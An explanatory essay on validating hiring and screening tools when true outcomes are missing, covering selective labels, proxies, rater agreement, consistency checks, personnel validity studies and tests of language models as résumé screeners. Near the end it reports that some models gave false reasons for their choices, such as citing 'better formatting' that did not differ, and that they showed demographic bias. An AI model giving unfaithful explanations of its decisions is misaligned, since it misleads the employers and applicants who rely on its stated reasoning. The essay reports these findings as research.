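Doctors test few people with a normal ECG, but those they test have worrying symptoms, and half of them turn out to be ill. A model trained only on tested patients' ECGs and results will therefore rate a normal ECG as more dangerous than an abnormal one, although the opposite is true among untested people.

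Schubert and colleagues trained three models on patients who had undergone the invasive test, to predict which would need a procedure to restore blood flow. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The models scored 0.740 to 0.770 among tested patients, but 0.381 to 0.478 among untested patients, which is worse than chance.

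These two sets of scores use different outcomes, which may explain some of the drop. Untested patients had no diagnosis, so the researchers counted serious cardiac events and deaths within 30 days instead. This change is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because models trained on the forms of disease that ECGs do show still scored 0.680 to 0.709, while one trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, scored 0.310.

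### Comparing two tools

Two tools can sometimes be compared even when some outcomes are unknown. Suppose a second tool would advance 150 of the chain's 200 hires and reject everyone else. Of the 50 hires it would reject, 45 failed and 5 succeeded. Both tools treat the other 950 applicants identically, so the second is right in 40 more cases, however the 800 applicants who weren't hired would have performed. Its accuracy could be anywhere from 18% to 98%, but it is certainly four percentage points higher than the first tool's.

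Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, extend this reasoning to fairness between two groups. When the observed data allow it, they construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. They measure unfairness as the difference between the two groups' rates of favourable decisions, which an employer can calculate without knowing any outcomes. An employer or regulator may therefore be able to show that a better tool exists without knowing how good either tool is.

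### What a proxy can hide

So far we have assumed that the chain can recognize a success. Often it has only a proxy, such as a supervisor's rating. Suppose the tool's score correlates 0.5 with supervisors' ratings, and the ratings correlate 0.6 with workers' true worth to the firm. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) The score may still be unrelated to workers' true worth, even with both of these positive correlations.

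Put the score *S*, the rating *R* and the worth *W* on scales with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each of *S* and *W* then splits into a part that follows the rating and a remainder that does not correlate with it:

- *S* = 0.5*R* + *e*
- *W* = 0.6*R* + *f*

Here *e* is whatever the score picks up that ratings don't reflect, and *f* is whatever makes a worker valuable that supervisors miss. The variance of *e* is 1 − 0.5² = 0.75, and that of *f* is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. Multiplying the two equations and averaging gives:

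correlation of *S* and *W* = 0.5 × 0.6 + cov(*e*, *f*)

The covariance of two quantities cannot be larger, in either direction, than the product of their standard deviations, which is √0.75 × √0.64, or about 0.69. The correlation between score and worth therefore lies somewhere between 0.30 − 0.69 and 0.30 + 0.69, or from about −0.39 to 0.99. For any two correlations *a* and *b*, the range is:

*ab* ± √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

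The ratings look the same at both ends of the range. Near the top, the tool detects virtues that supervisors overlook, such as patience with new staff when the supervisor is out, while at the bottom it favours people with faults they overlook, such as skipping safety checks.

People who multiply 0.5 by 0.6 to get 0.30 are assuming that *e* and *f* do not correlate, which means that the tool is neither better nor worse than chance at spotting what supervisors miss. Without that assumption, the range excludes zero only if *a*² + *b*² is greater than 1. If ratings correlate 0.6 with worth, the score must correlate more than 0.8 with the ratings before anyone can be sure that the score correlates positively with worth.

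The 0.6 is also hard to obtain, because calculating it requires measurements of true worth, and a firm that had those would not need the ratings. In practice the figure is usually a guess or comes from comparing one proxy with another. If nothing is known about the figure, the score's correlation with worth could be anything from −1 to 1.

A second proxy helps if it captures something different. Suppose the chain also has safety records, which correlate 0.6 with worth but are uncorrelated with ratings, and that the tool's score also correlates 0.5 with these records. With both proxies, the same derivation puts the correlation between the score and worth at 0.60 ± 0.37, or from about 0.23 to 0.97, so it must be positive.

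Adding the wrong kind of data can make a predictive model worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* challenges the widespread view that extra information is at worst useless to such a model. Suppose the correlation between ratings and worth is again 0.6, and the rest of each rating is favouritism unrelated to worth. A skills test correlates 0.7 with worth, and a record of who went to the supervisor's old school correlates 0.7 with favouritism. The test and the school record are otherwise unrelated.

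| Model trained to predict ratings from | Correlation with ratings | Correlation with worth |
|---|---|---|
| Skills test only | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Skills test and school | 0.70 | 0.42 |

Adding the school made the tool much worse at finding good workers, but a vendor who validates against ratings will report a large improvement.

### Agreement with experts

If no outcome will do even as a proxy, a vendor can ask experts. Take a large pool of experienced recruiters who judge whether applicants are suitable. On half of the applicants they split 60/40, and on the other half 90/10. Two recruiters chosen at random agree when both hold the majority view or both hold the minority view:

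- 60/40 cases: 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%
- 90/10 cases: 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%

Overall, two randomly chosen recruiters agree 67% of the time. A machine that always gives the majority verdict agrees with a random recruiter in 60% of the first group of cases and 90% of the second, or 75% overall. No machine can do better with this pool, because any other verdict would match fewer recruiters. The vendor can therefore truthfully advertise that its tool agrees with experts more often than experts agree with each other.

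That does not show the machine is right. If the majority is right about the 90/10 cases and wrong about the 60/40 cases, the machine is right half the time. The average recruiter is then right in 90% of the 90/10 cases and 40% of the 60/40 cases, or 65% overall, which is better than the machine.

Agreement does set a limit on how good the recruiters can be, provided that each case has a correct answer. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, observe that two raters who are both right must agree, so they agree at least as often as they are both right. If one rater's being right never makes it less likely that another is, then both are right at least as often as the square of their average accuracy (for a large pool). It follows that:

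average accuracy ≤ √agreement

For the recruiters this is √0.67, so on average they are right at most 82% of the time. Agreement does not set a minimum on accuracy, because raters who all make the same mistakes agree perfectly.

Xu and colleagues also assume that where the experts' combined label is wrong, the machine still gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. The machine's rate of agreement with the experts' label is then a lower bound on its accuracy. If it exceeds the upper bound for the average human, they call the machine superhuman. They checked their assumptions on artificial tasks with known answers, then applied the method to judging the sentiment of texts and whether one sentence follows from another. Some models met the superhuman standard on these tasks.

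The method can give the wrong result when its added assumption is false. The majority machine agrees with the recruiters' majority label 100% of the time, far above the ceiling of 82%, so the method would classify it as superhuman. But if the close cases all go the other way, the machine is right only 50% of the time, which is worse than the average recruiter. The assumption fails in that scenario because the machine repeats every mistake the majority makes. Nobody could discover this from the recruiters' labels alone, because identifying the mistakes requires knowing the right answers.

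### Models with a hidden true label

Statistical models can go further than counting agreements and estimate what the right answers are. The best-known is the one that Dawid and Skene proposed in 1979. As *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (2020) sets it out, each item belongs to one "true" category that nobody observes, and each rater has a table of probabilities for calling an item of one category by the name of another. Given the true category, the raters err independently:

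P(all ratings | true category *k*) = product over raters of P(that rater's rating | *k*)

The usual fitting procedure starts with a guess at the true categories and uses it to estimate each rater's errors. It then uses those estimates to improve the guess, giving more weight to raters who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

A simplified version shows where the estimates come from. Suppose all recruiters are right with the same probability *a*, whatever the true answer. Two of them agree if both are right or both are wrong, so *a*² + (1 − *a*)² = 0.67. The solutions are 0.79 and 0.21, so the recruiters would agree equally often if they were right 79% of the time or *wrong* 79% of the time. The modeller picks 0.79 by assuming that recruiters are better than chance. If suitable and unsuitable applicants are equally common, an applicant who wins a two-to-one vote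 then has a 79% probability of being suitable.

But the calculation would have produced the same 79% even if there were no right answer. For example, 60% of recruiters might value speed above patience with new staff while the rest do not, without either group being mistaken. The equation cannot represent this possibility, because *a* is defined as the probability of matching the true answer. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) compares the Dawid–Skene model to a communication channel in which the true label is the input and each rater's response is a noisy output. Several noisy responses can be combined to recover the true label, but only if one exists.

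More ratings can show that a particular version of the model is wrong. If every recruiter had the same 79% chance of being right and erred independently, a large pool would split about 79/21 on every applicant, so splits of 60/40 on some and 90/10 on others would count against that version. The modeller can then let cases differ in difficulty, so that recruiters are right 60% of the time on hard ones and 90% on easy ones. This fits the splits perfectly, but so does a description in which there is no hidden label and recruiters simply apply different standards. Both predict the same ratings, so collecting more cannot show which is true. The second description may be the true one where parity holds or where more than one rating is reasonable.

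Automated judgements also depend on the question put to raters. *Judging facts, judging norms* reports that they differ according to whether the labels were gathered as facts or as judgements about norms. Asking recruiters whether an application contains a two-year gap may therefore be a poor way to train a tool to decide whether the gap should count against someone. A hidden-label model would estimate a "true" answer from either set of labels, but it would not show which question the employer should have asked.

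Known answers for some items provide evidence of accuracy that agreement alone cannot. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the Dawid–Skene model to labels that two language models had given to programmers' comments. It used 400 human annotations to set the method's starting values and built in an expectation that the two classifiers were more often right than wrong. That expectation is sensible for a question such as what task a comment describes. The method's assumption that the classifiers err independently is still a risk, because it would treat any mistakes they share as signs of reliability. If the method were applied to job applicants, the equivalent annotations would be recruiters' verdicts, with the same weakness as any proxy taken from recruiters' choices.

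### Disagreement as evidence of error

Disagreement can be more informative than agreement. In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) notes that two experts who give different answers on a test cannot both be fully correct, whereas complete agreement rules out no possible result.

Counting the disagreements between two programs can show that at least one is not accurate enough, even when no correct label is known. Suppose both programs mark the same 100 applicants as suitable or unsuitable and disagree about 30 of them. If every applicant has one correct label, each disagreement contains exactly one error, so the programs made at least 30 errors between them. At least one program therefore made 15 or more errors, which makes it at most 85% accurate. An employer who requires 90% accuracy from both knows that at least one falls short,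 but not which one. If the programs had agreed on all 100 applicants, their accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%.

In *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025), Corrada-Emmanuel builds an alarm of this kind for LLM judges, language models that score other models' answers. He demonstrates it on 25 comparisons between pairs of answers, too few to show how useful it would be in practice. Human experts agree on such comparisons only about 80% of the time, and he treats the majority vote as the ground truth. The alarm can therefore show that a judge departs from the majority too often, but a judge with a defensible minority view would also set it off.

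### Consistency checks

Testers can also compare a tool with itself. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give the general rule. If a set of inputs has some relation *P*, and *P* guarantees that the correct answers have a relation *Q*, then the tool's answers should have the relation *Q* too:

*P*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …) ⇒ *Q*(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂), …)

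Here *f*(*x*) is the tool's answer to input *x*. For example, someone who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. A forecaster who breaks this rule has made at least one mistake, whatever happens in the tournament.

For a tool that compares applicants two at a time, an obvious rule is that "better than" cannot go round in a circle. If the tool prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, at least one of the three verdicts is wrong. Reversing any one of them restores a consistent order:

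- reverse the first, and the order is B, C, A
- reverse the second, and it is C, A, B
- reverse the third, and it is A, B, C

The cycle alone gives testers no reason to prefer one of these repairs, but cycles do limit how accurate the tool can be. Ten applicants make 45 pairs. If testers find five cycles, no two of which share a pair, at least five of the 45 verdicts are wrong, so the tool is at most 89% accurate on those pairs.

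This test can detect errors in the majority machine. Suppose one recruiter ranks three applicants A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each recruiter is consistent, but if a machine gives the majority verdict on each pair, its verdicts form a cycle. The machine agrees with the recruiters as often as any machine could, yet at least one of its verdicts must be wrong.

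A cycle proves an error only if the tool's output means that one applicant is better than the other. If A, B and C are on a par and the output means only "A is an acceptable choice over B", all three outputs could be correct.

Another type of check changes a detail that should make no difference. Chess engines are a good test because they play far better than any human, yet nobody can say for certain how good most positions are. If a position has no pawns and castling is no longer possible, rotating or mirroring the board cannot affect who is winning. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, which rates positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, on 200,000 such positions. In 0.09% of them, or about 180 positions, its ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.5. Despite its excellent record over whole games, the engine made serious errors about individual positions that even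 a beginner could recognise once someone had found them.

They also tested bail decisions by GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI language model current in 2023. For each of 1,560 suspects, they created versions with a better or worse criminal record and changed nothing else. In 78 cases, or 5%, the model denied bail to the original suspect but granted it to a version with a worse record. The rate is weak evidence about current models, but the method applies equally to them.

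In their formal framework, Fluri and colleagues assume that a correct answer exists even though nobody knows it. The bail test does not need this assumption. People who disagree about whom to release, or who doubt that there is a uniquely right answer, can still agree beforehand that adding a felony to someone's record should not get them released. Similarly, someone who thinks there is no best applicant can insist that changing an applicant's name should not alter the ranking. Consistency checks therefore work on some evaluative outputs even if there is no correct answer for a hidden-label model to estimate.

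Passing such a check shows only that the tool did not break that rule on those inputs. A program that refused bail to everyone would pass the bail test. One that ranked applicants alphabetically, or in exactly the wrong order, would never produce a cycle. A tool that does better on one check may not do better on another. When Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to consider each forecasting question together with its opposite, it gave badly inconsistent probabilities for an event and its opposite on 2.9% of questions, down from 10.9%. But it gave very different answers to reworded questions in 17.3% of cases, up from 12.5%.

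Testers can find more failures by searching for them than by sampling at random. In the chess experiments, a search that repeatedly modified positions to make the ratings diverge found up to nine times as many. To find out which verdict is wrong, testers need some answers from another source. If everyone accepts that B is obviously better than C, and that C is obviously better than A, then the tool's preference for A over B must be the mistake. If an applicant's score changes with her name, an independent assessment of her application might show which score was more accurate.

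## Selection tools tested against later outcomes

An employer that records how its hires turn out can test its selection methods against those results. Personnel psychologists have studied interviews and tests this way for about a century, and economists have more recently run field experiments on hiring software. The researchers replace "best applicant" with something they can record, such as a supervisor's rating or whether a new hire is still there after a month.

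### Validity coefficients

A validity coefficient is the correlation between people's scores on a selection method and a measure of their job performance, usually a supervisor's rating. Published coefficients are often higher than the correlations researchers observe, because researchers correct for two problems. First, supervisors' ratings contain errors, which weaken the correlation. Second, firms have ratings only for people they hired. If a firm hired only people with high test scores, its employees' scores lie close together, and the correlation is weaker than it would be among all applicants. Psychologists call this second problem range restriction, and it is a form of the selective-labels problem.

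In 1998, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published an influential summary that gave cognitive ability tests a validity of 0.51. The studies behind that figure had found an average correlation of 0.28. Correcting for errors in the ratings raised it to 0.28/√0.60, or 0.36, and correcting for range restriction raised that by 42%, to 0.51.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, argue that the second correction was much too large. Researchers had usually estimated it from studies that tested applicants and later measured how the hires performed. But about 80% of the studies they applied it to had tested existing employees, whom the firm had hired by some other method. A firm that hires the top half of scorers on a test cuts the spread of scores among its staff to 60% of the spread among applicants. If the firm instead hires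 by interview and tests its staff later, at least 90% of the spread remains, provided that interview and test scores correlate at 0.5 or less and the firm hired more than one applicant in ten. Little correction is needed in that case.

Sackett and colleagues therefore dropped the correction wherever they saw no sound basis for it. They also used some newer data, and most estimates fell:

| Selection method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate |
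|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge tests | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work samples | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability tests | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interviews | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

These are averages, and individual studies vary widely. A follow-up article, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), puts the middle 80% of validities for structured interviews between 0.18 and 0.66. An employer therefore can't assume that its own interviews have the average validity of 0.42.

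Some critics reply that range restriction can also matter in studies of existing employees. Sackett and colleagues agree that it can, but only if the old and new selection methods correlate above 0.7 and the firm hired at most one applicant in ten. They find it implausible that the average study met both conditions. When they allowed for some range restriction and assumed less reliable ratings, their estimate for structured interviews rose to 0.48, still below the 1998 figure.

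The correction shows that the apparent trade-off between a diverse workforce and a capable one was partly a statistical mistake. White test-takers score on average 0.79 standard deviations higher than Black test-takers on cognitive ability tests, so an employer who relies on these tests will usually reject more Black applicants. Dropping the ability test from a set of six selection methods cut their combined validity from 0.66 to 0.46 on the old estimates, but cuts it only from 0.61 to 0.56 on the new ones.

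### What the ratings measure

Psychologists measure the reliability of ratings by how closely two supervisors agree about the same workers. Shen (2014) cites an older estimate of 0.52, from 40 studies. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) estimates 0.65 from 132 samples, with less agreement about managers (0.57) than about other staff (0.68). The choice of estimate affects a selection tool's published validity. An observed correlation of 0.25 becomes 0.35 when corrected with the older figure and 0.31 with the newer one.

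This correction removes only the errors that supervisors don't share. If every supervisor in a warehouse overrates talkative people, their ratings will agree, and a test that picks out talkative people will appear to predict performance.

Many studies also report only a supervisor's rating of "overall performance", according to Sackett and colleagues, without saying whether it covers helpfulness to colleagues or just the quality and quantity of the work. A review of 113 studies from this century puts the validity of cognitive ability tests at 0.23, a further drop. The review suggests that employers now count teamwork as part of good performance, which may explain the drop because teamwork depends less on cognitive ability. If so, the tests may measure ability as well as ever, and their validity fell because employers now mean something different by "performance".

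Hiring software faces the same standard. Campion (2025), in *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning*, reviews nearly 20 studies and concludes that machine-learning tools predict performance about as well as ability tests, whose correlation with performance he puts at 0.20 before correction and 0.40 after. But his figures for ability tests come from a 2007 article, and the later estimates of 0.31 and 0.23 make matching those tests less impressive. Employers may also learn little from published research about the product they are offered. Tippins, Oswald and McPhail (2021), in *Scientific, Legal, and Ethical Concerns About AI-Based Personnel Selection Tools*, complain that the evidence behind vendors' claims of better prediction is often unavailable.

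### One pair of applicants

A validity coefficient can be turned into the chance that a ranking puts two particular people in the right order. Suppose an employer uses structured interviews with a validity of 0.42, and picks two applicants at random. The calculation assumes that:

- interview scores and job performance both follow bell curves, with a straight-line relationship between them (a bivariate normal distribution)
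- the validity of 0.42 holds for this job and this pool of applicants
- "performance" means what supervisors' ratings would show if they contained no random error

For a validity *r*, the chance that the higher scorer is also the better performer is:

1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

With *r* = 0.42, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen candidates has a 64% chance of performing better, compared with 50% for a coin toss. With the old estimate of 0.51, the chance would be 67%. Across the middle 80% of studies, validity ranges from 0.18 to 0.66, and the chance from 56% to 73%.

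Those figures average over close pairs and obvious ones. If the two scores are *d* standard deviations apart, the chance is Φ(*rd*/√(2(1 − *r*²))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a validity of 0.42:

| Gap between the two scores | Chance that the higher scorer performs better |
|---|---|
| 0.2 standard deviations | 53% |
| 1 standard deviation | 63% |
| 2 standard deviations | 74% |

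If applicants 4 and 7 from the warehouse example have nearly equal scores, the interview gives the employer almost no basis for choosing between them.

The same interview can still be worth using. The top scorer among ten applicants scores on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so her expected performance is 1.54 × 0.42, or about 0.65 standard deviations above that of the average applicant. An employer who fills hundreds of posts this way will have a noticeably better workforce than one who picks at random, but about one in four of these top scorers will perform worse than the average applicant would have.

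### An experiment with software engineers

Validity studies describe people a firm has already hired, whereas an experiment can show what happens when the firm changes how it chooses. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reports an experiment at a large company recruiting software engineers. The company trained an algorithm on four years of past applications to predict who would receive a job offer. Over roughly a year, the algorithm scored about 40,000 applications and approved about 800, all with a predicted chance of at least 10%. The company gave automatic interviews to a random half of these 800, while its recruiters screened everyone else as usual. The interviewers did not know about the experiment.

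Recruiters would have interviewed about half of the approved applicants. Automatic interviews raised the share to about 80%, and most of the rest had already withdrawn. In round numbers, with 400 approved applicants in each group, 320 got an interview in the group with automatic interviews, compared with 200 in the group where recruiters decided. The extra 120 are people whom the algorithm approved but recruiters would have turned down. If the first group received 44 more job offers than the second, those offers must have gone to the extra 120, so 37% of them passed.

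Cowgill reports that applicants whom only the algorithm chose were 14% more likely to pass the interview than those whom both the algorithm and the recruiters chose. They were also more likely to accept an offer, and once hired they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. These figures are provisional because the paper is an unfinished draft with some comparisons left blank. The increase in accepted offers is 18% in one place and about 15% in another.

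Each outcome also has limits as a measure of a good engineer. The company built the algorithm to predict job offers, so the algorithm's success at predicting them is less surprising. Cowgill measured productivity by the lines of code engineers added and deleted. This measure does not depend on an interviewer's opinion, but a good programmer may solve a problem in fewer lines. Colleagues reviewed all new code, which limited padding.

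The company made an offer to everyone who passed its interviews, so the experiment tested whether the algorithm could find additional people who were good enough. This is easier than ranking ten people for one post.

Cowgill also suggests how an algorithm can improve on the biased decisions it learns from. Suppose recruiters usually reject applicants from little-known colleges, but occasionally let one through because they are in a good mood. The algorithm can learn from those exceptions how such applicants perform. If the recruiters always rejected these applicants, the data would contain no exceptions and the algorithm would learn to repeat the bias. In the experiment, the gains came mainly from unconventional applicants, such as people without a referral or a degree from an elite college.

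For the same reason, it is risky to judge a tool by its internal weights alone. An algorithm may count inexperience against applicants and still help inexperienced people get interviews, if the recruiters it replaces penalised inexperience more heavily.

### Hiring as exploration

A firm can deliberately interview some people it knows little about instead of relying on recruiters' inconsistency. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) designed a résumé-screening algorithm that does this. It scores applicants on their predicted chance of success and adds what MIT Sloan calls an "exploration bonus" for those whose quality is most uncertain.

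An invented example shows how the bonus works. A firm has interviewed 400 economics graduates and hired 100, or 25%. It has interviewed only ten philosophy graduates and hired two, or 20%. A conventional algorithm would keep choosing economists. But the estimate for philosophers is very uncertain, with a standard error of about 13 percentage points, compared with about 2 for economists. If the algorithm adds one standard error to each estimate, philosophers score 33% and economists 27%, so it chooses a philosopher next. If the firm eventually interviews 100 philosophers and hires 20, their score falls to 24% and the algorithm goes back to economists. The firm then has a more precise estimate for philosophers, which it might never have obtained with a conventional algorithm.

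Using recruitment data for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 firm, Li and colleagues find that this approach improves the quality of the applicants selected for interview, measured by whether the firm eventually hires them. This measure helps the firm see whether it is wasting fewer interviews, but it doesn't show whether the people it hired did the job well. If interviewers wrongly reject a certain kind of applicant, the algorithm will learn that such applicants are poor prospects, however many of them it selects. The study also faces the selective-labels problem for applicants the firm never interviewed.

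### AI interviewers

For a much larger experiment, reported in *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel worked with a recruitment firm that randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The jobs were entry-level customer service posts in the Philippines, according to *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025), an article on the recruiting news site ERE. In all three groups, human recruiters evaluated the interviews and made the hiring decisions, also considering the results of a standardised test.

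AI-led interviews increased job offers by 12%, the number of people who started work by 18%, and the number still employed after 30 days by 17%, contrary to what professional recruiters had predicted.

These percentages refer to all applicants, including those who never got an offer. Suppose human-led interviews produced 100 new employees, of whom 80 stayed for a month. The same number of AI-led interviews would then produce 118 new employees, of whom about 94 stayed. The share who stayed is almost the same (80% and 79%), so the employer gained more workers, but the average new worker was no more likely to stay. Empiricrafting's *Can an AI Interview You Better Than a Human?*, a discussion of the paper, also reports no significant difference in dismissals.

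This result still counts in favour of the AI interviews. If recruiters had simply become less selective, the additional hires would probably have been worse than the others, and at least over the first month they don't seem to have been. The AI agent may have drawn out information that helped recruiters recognise suitable people they would otherwise have missed. But 30 days is a short time, and retention is only a proxy for being good at the job.

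Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* misleadingly presents the study as an evaluation of "machine screening", although people did the screening. In the July 2026 version of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel describe AI agents more precisely as technologies for collecting information. The experiment is evidence for letting a machine ask the questions, but it provides no direct evidence about letting a machine judge the answers.

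### Bail and health care

Two well-known studies outside hiring show how much it matters which outcome a program predicts. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues examined several hundred thousand bail decisions in New York City. They trained a program to predict whether a defendant would fail to appear in court, then simulated releasing defendants according to its predictions. They estimated that the city could reduce failures to appear by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in failures to appear.

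Courts record whether a defendant turned up, so nobody has to judge the outcome. But judges may have other aims, such as preventing violence or letting a defendant keep their job. A judge who jails a defendant with a low risk of missing court may have made a mistake or been worried about something the program doesn't predict. Kleinberg and colleagues tested for some other aims and found that the simulated rule could also reduce violent crime and racial disparities in jailing. That makes it less likely that the judges did better on an aim the program ignores, although the researchers could only test aims for which they had data.

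*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examines a commercial program that hospitals used to find patients who needed extra care. The program predicted how much each patient's care would cost, which was the wrong outcome for that purpose. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients, so a test against cost would have revealed no problem.

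But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They could detect the problem because they had other evidence of illness, such as chronic conditions and laboratory results. An employer whose supervisors consistently underrate a group of workers may have no comparable evidence to reveal the mistake.

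### Auditing the quality itself

Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022) argue in *A Silicon Valley love triangle* that most audits of hiring tools check only whether a tool favours people of a certain race or sex. They think auditors should also ask whether the quality the tool claims to detect is real, and whether its data can reveal it.

One example of a selection tool is software that analyses facial expressions in a video interview to decide whether an applicant is trustworthy. An auditor might find that it gives men and women the same average score. But if facial expressions don't reveal trustworthiness, the software treats both groups equally badly. Asking whether it works as intended also makes little sense, because what its designers intended was never possible.

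Sloane and colleagues propose that auditors record seven things about a tool: its name, the stage of hiring at which an employer uses it, its goal, its data, how it works, the assumptions behind it, and where those assumptions come from. They try this on four commercial products, relying on public information. They say one product is based on the assumption that performance in a computer game predicts success at work, and they trace this to the eugenicist idea that ability is innate and that tests can reveal it.

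The last step is the least convincing, because the origins of an idea can give an auditor reason to look closely at a test but don't show that the test fails. Cognitive ability tests have a similar history, and they predict supervisors' ratings to some extent. An employer would learn more by checking whether game scores predict several measures of good work, and whether they still do among people who are equally used to computer games.

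Sloane and colleagues are right, though, that a correlation with ratings is not enough. If the facial-analysis software favours people who smile a lot, and supervisors overrate the same people, the software will have a respectable validity coefficient without detecting anything about trustworthiness. A randomised experiment that used the same ratings would not expose the error.

A better outcome measure could fix that mistake, but it would not settle individual cases. If a tool had a validity of 0.42 against a good measure, an employer could defend using it by saying that its hires do better on average. But if applicant 7 narrowly came second and asked whether she was the weaker candidate, the employer could honestly tell her only that it was slightly more likely than not.

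## Controlled tests of language models as evaluators

An employer that checks a screening tool by waiting to see how its hires turn out gets an answer slowly, and learns nothing about the people it rejected. A faster method is to write two applications that are identical except that one applicant also has a skill the job requires. The tester then knows which application is better before running the tool. Some recruiters screen résumés with large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and researchers have used this method to test these models.

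### Résumé pairs with a known answer

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, built such pairs from 186 job descriptions on the recruitment platform Greenhouse. They had language models do most of the writing:

1. A model sorted each job description into required and preferred qualifications.
2. It wrote a base résumé that met every requirement and had none of the preferred extras.
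3. For unequal pairs, it made weaker versions by removing one, two or three required qualifications at random, and stronger versions by adding one, two or three preferred ones.
4. For equal pairs, it copied the base résumé and reworded it without changing the qualifications. Each copy then got a different signal of race and sex, such as a name or an award from a professional association.

The known answer depends on the rule that an applicant who has every relevant qualification another has, and at least one more, is the better applicant. This rule is useful because nobody has to choose weights to apply it. In the warehouse example, the order of applicants 4 and 7 depended on how much speed counted. If applicant 4 had also scored nine for training, she would have come first whenever speed counted at all. An employer could object that overqualified people leave early, but the rule is hard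 to dispute as a minimum standard.

The researchers read 80 of the pairs themselves and removed four with minor errors. They also dropped pairs that differed only trivially. These corrections changed no model's score by more than three percentage points.

They then gave the pairs to nine models, which could choose either applicant or decline to choose:

| Model | Chose the better applicant, one qualification apart | Chose the better applicant, three apart | Declined to choose between equals |
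|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 72% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 91–95% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73–84% | 95–99% | 75% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 96–99% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |

In each range, the lower figure is for résumés written by Claude Sonnet 4 and the higher for those written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last column covers only software engineering posts.

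When one applicant had three more qualifications than the other, most of the models were nearly always right. When the difference was one qualification, even the best model failed to pick the better applicant in about one pair out of ten. Castleman and colleagues suspect that differences this small are common among applicants for competitive posts. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer and larger models generally did better, so their successors are probably more accurate.

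The figures probably also overstate how well the models perform. When the researchers repeated the test with anonymised résumés that real people had posted on Reddit, the models chose the better applicant nine percentage points less often on average. Real résumés are messier, and it can be unclear whether someone has a qualification. The models also did slightly worse when the difference was a soft skill such as curiosity (81% correct) than when it was an educational credential (85%).

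### Declining to choose

Most of the failures were refusals. For the median model, 93% of the failures on unequal pairs were cases in which it declined to choose, and only 7% were cases in which it picked the weaker applicant. Two models with similar success rates can therefore be very different to use. On the software engineering pairs:

| Model | Chose the better | Declined | Chose the weaker |
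|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 26% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 12% | 14% |

The larger Llama was right in 72 of the 74 cases where it made a choice (97%), and the smaller one was right in 74 of 88 (84%). An employer who has a recruiter to review the undecided pairs would do much better with the larger model, despite its lower overall score.

A program that always declined to name a winner would score 100% on equal pairs and 0% on unequal ones, so the two results have to be read together. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 did well on both for software engineers. Across all the posts, though, most of the nine models named a winner in more than 10% of equal pairs.

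Some of the reasons the models gave for their choices were false. A model might state that two applicants were equally qualified and then choose one for "better formatting" when the formatting was much the same. Because a stated reason may not match the verdict in this way, it is risky to accept a model's explanation as the considerations behind its ranking. When an award or a membership revealed the applicants' race and sex, the models wrongly preferred White men in 14% of cases, against an average of 24% for the other groups. Earlier studies had found bias in the opposite direction, and Castleman and colleagues suspect that attempts to train it away have overcorrected.

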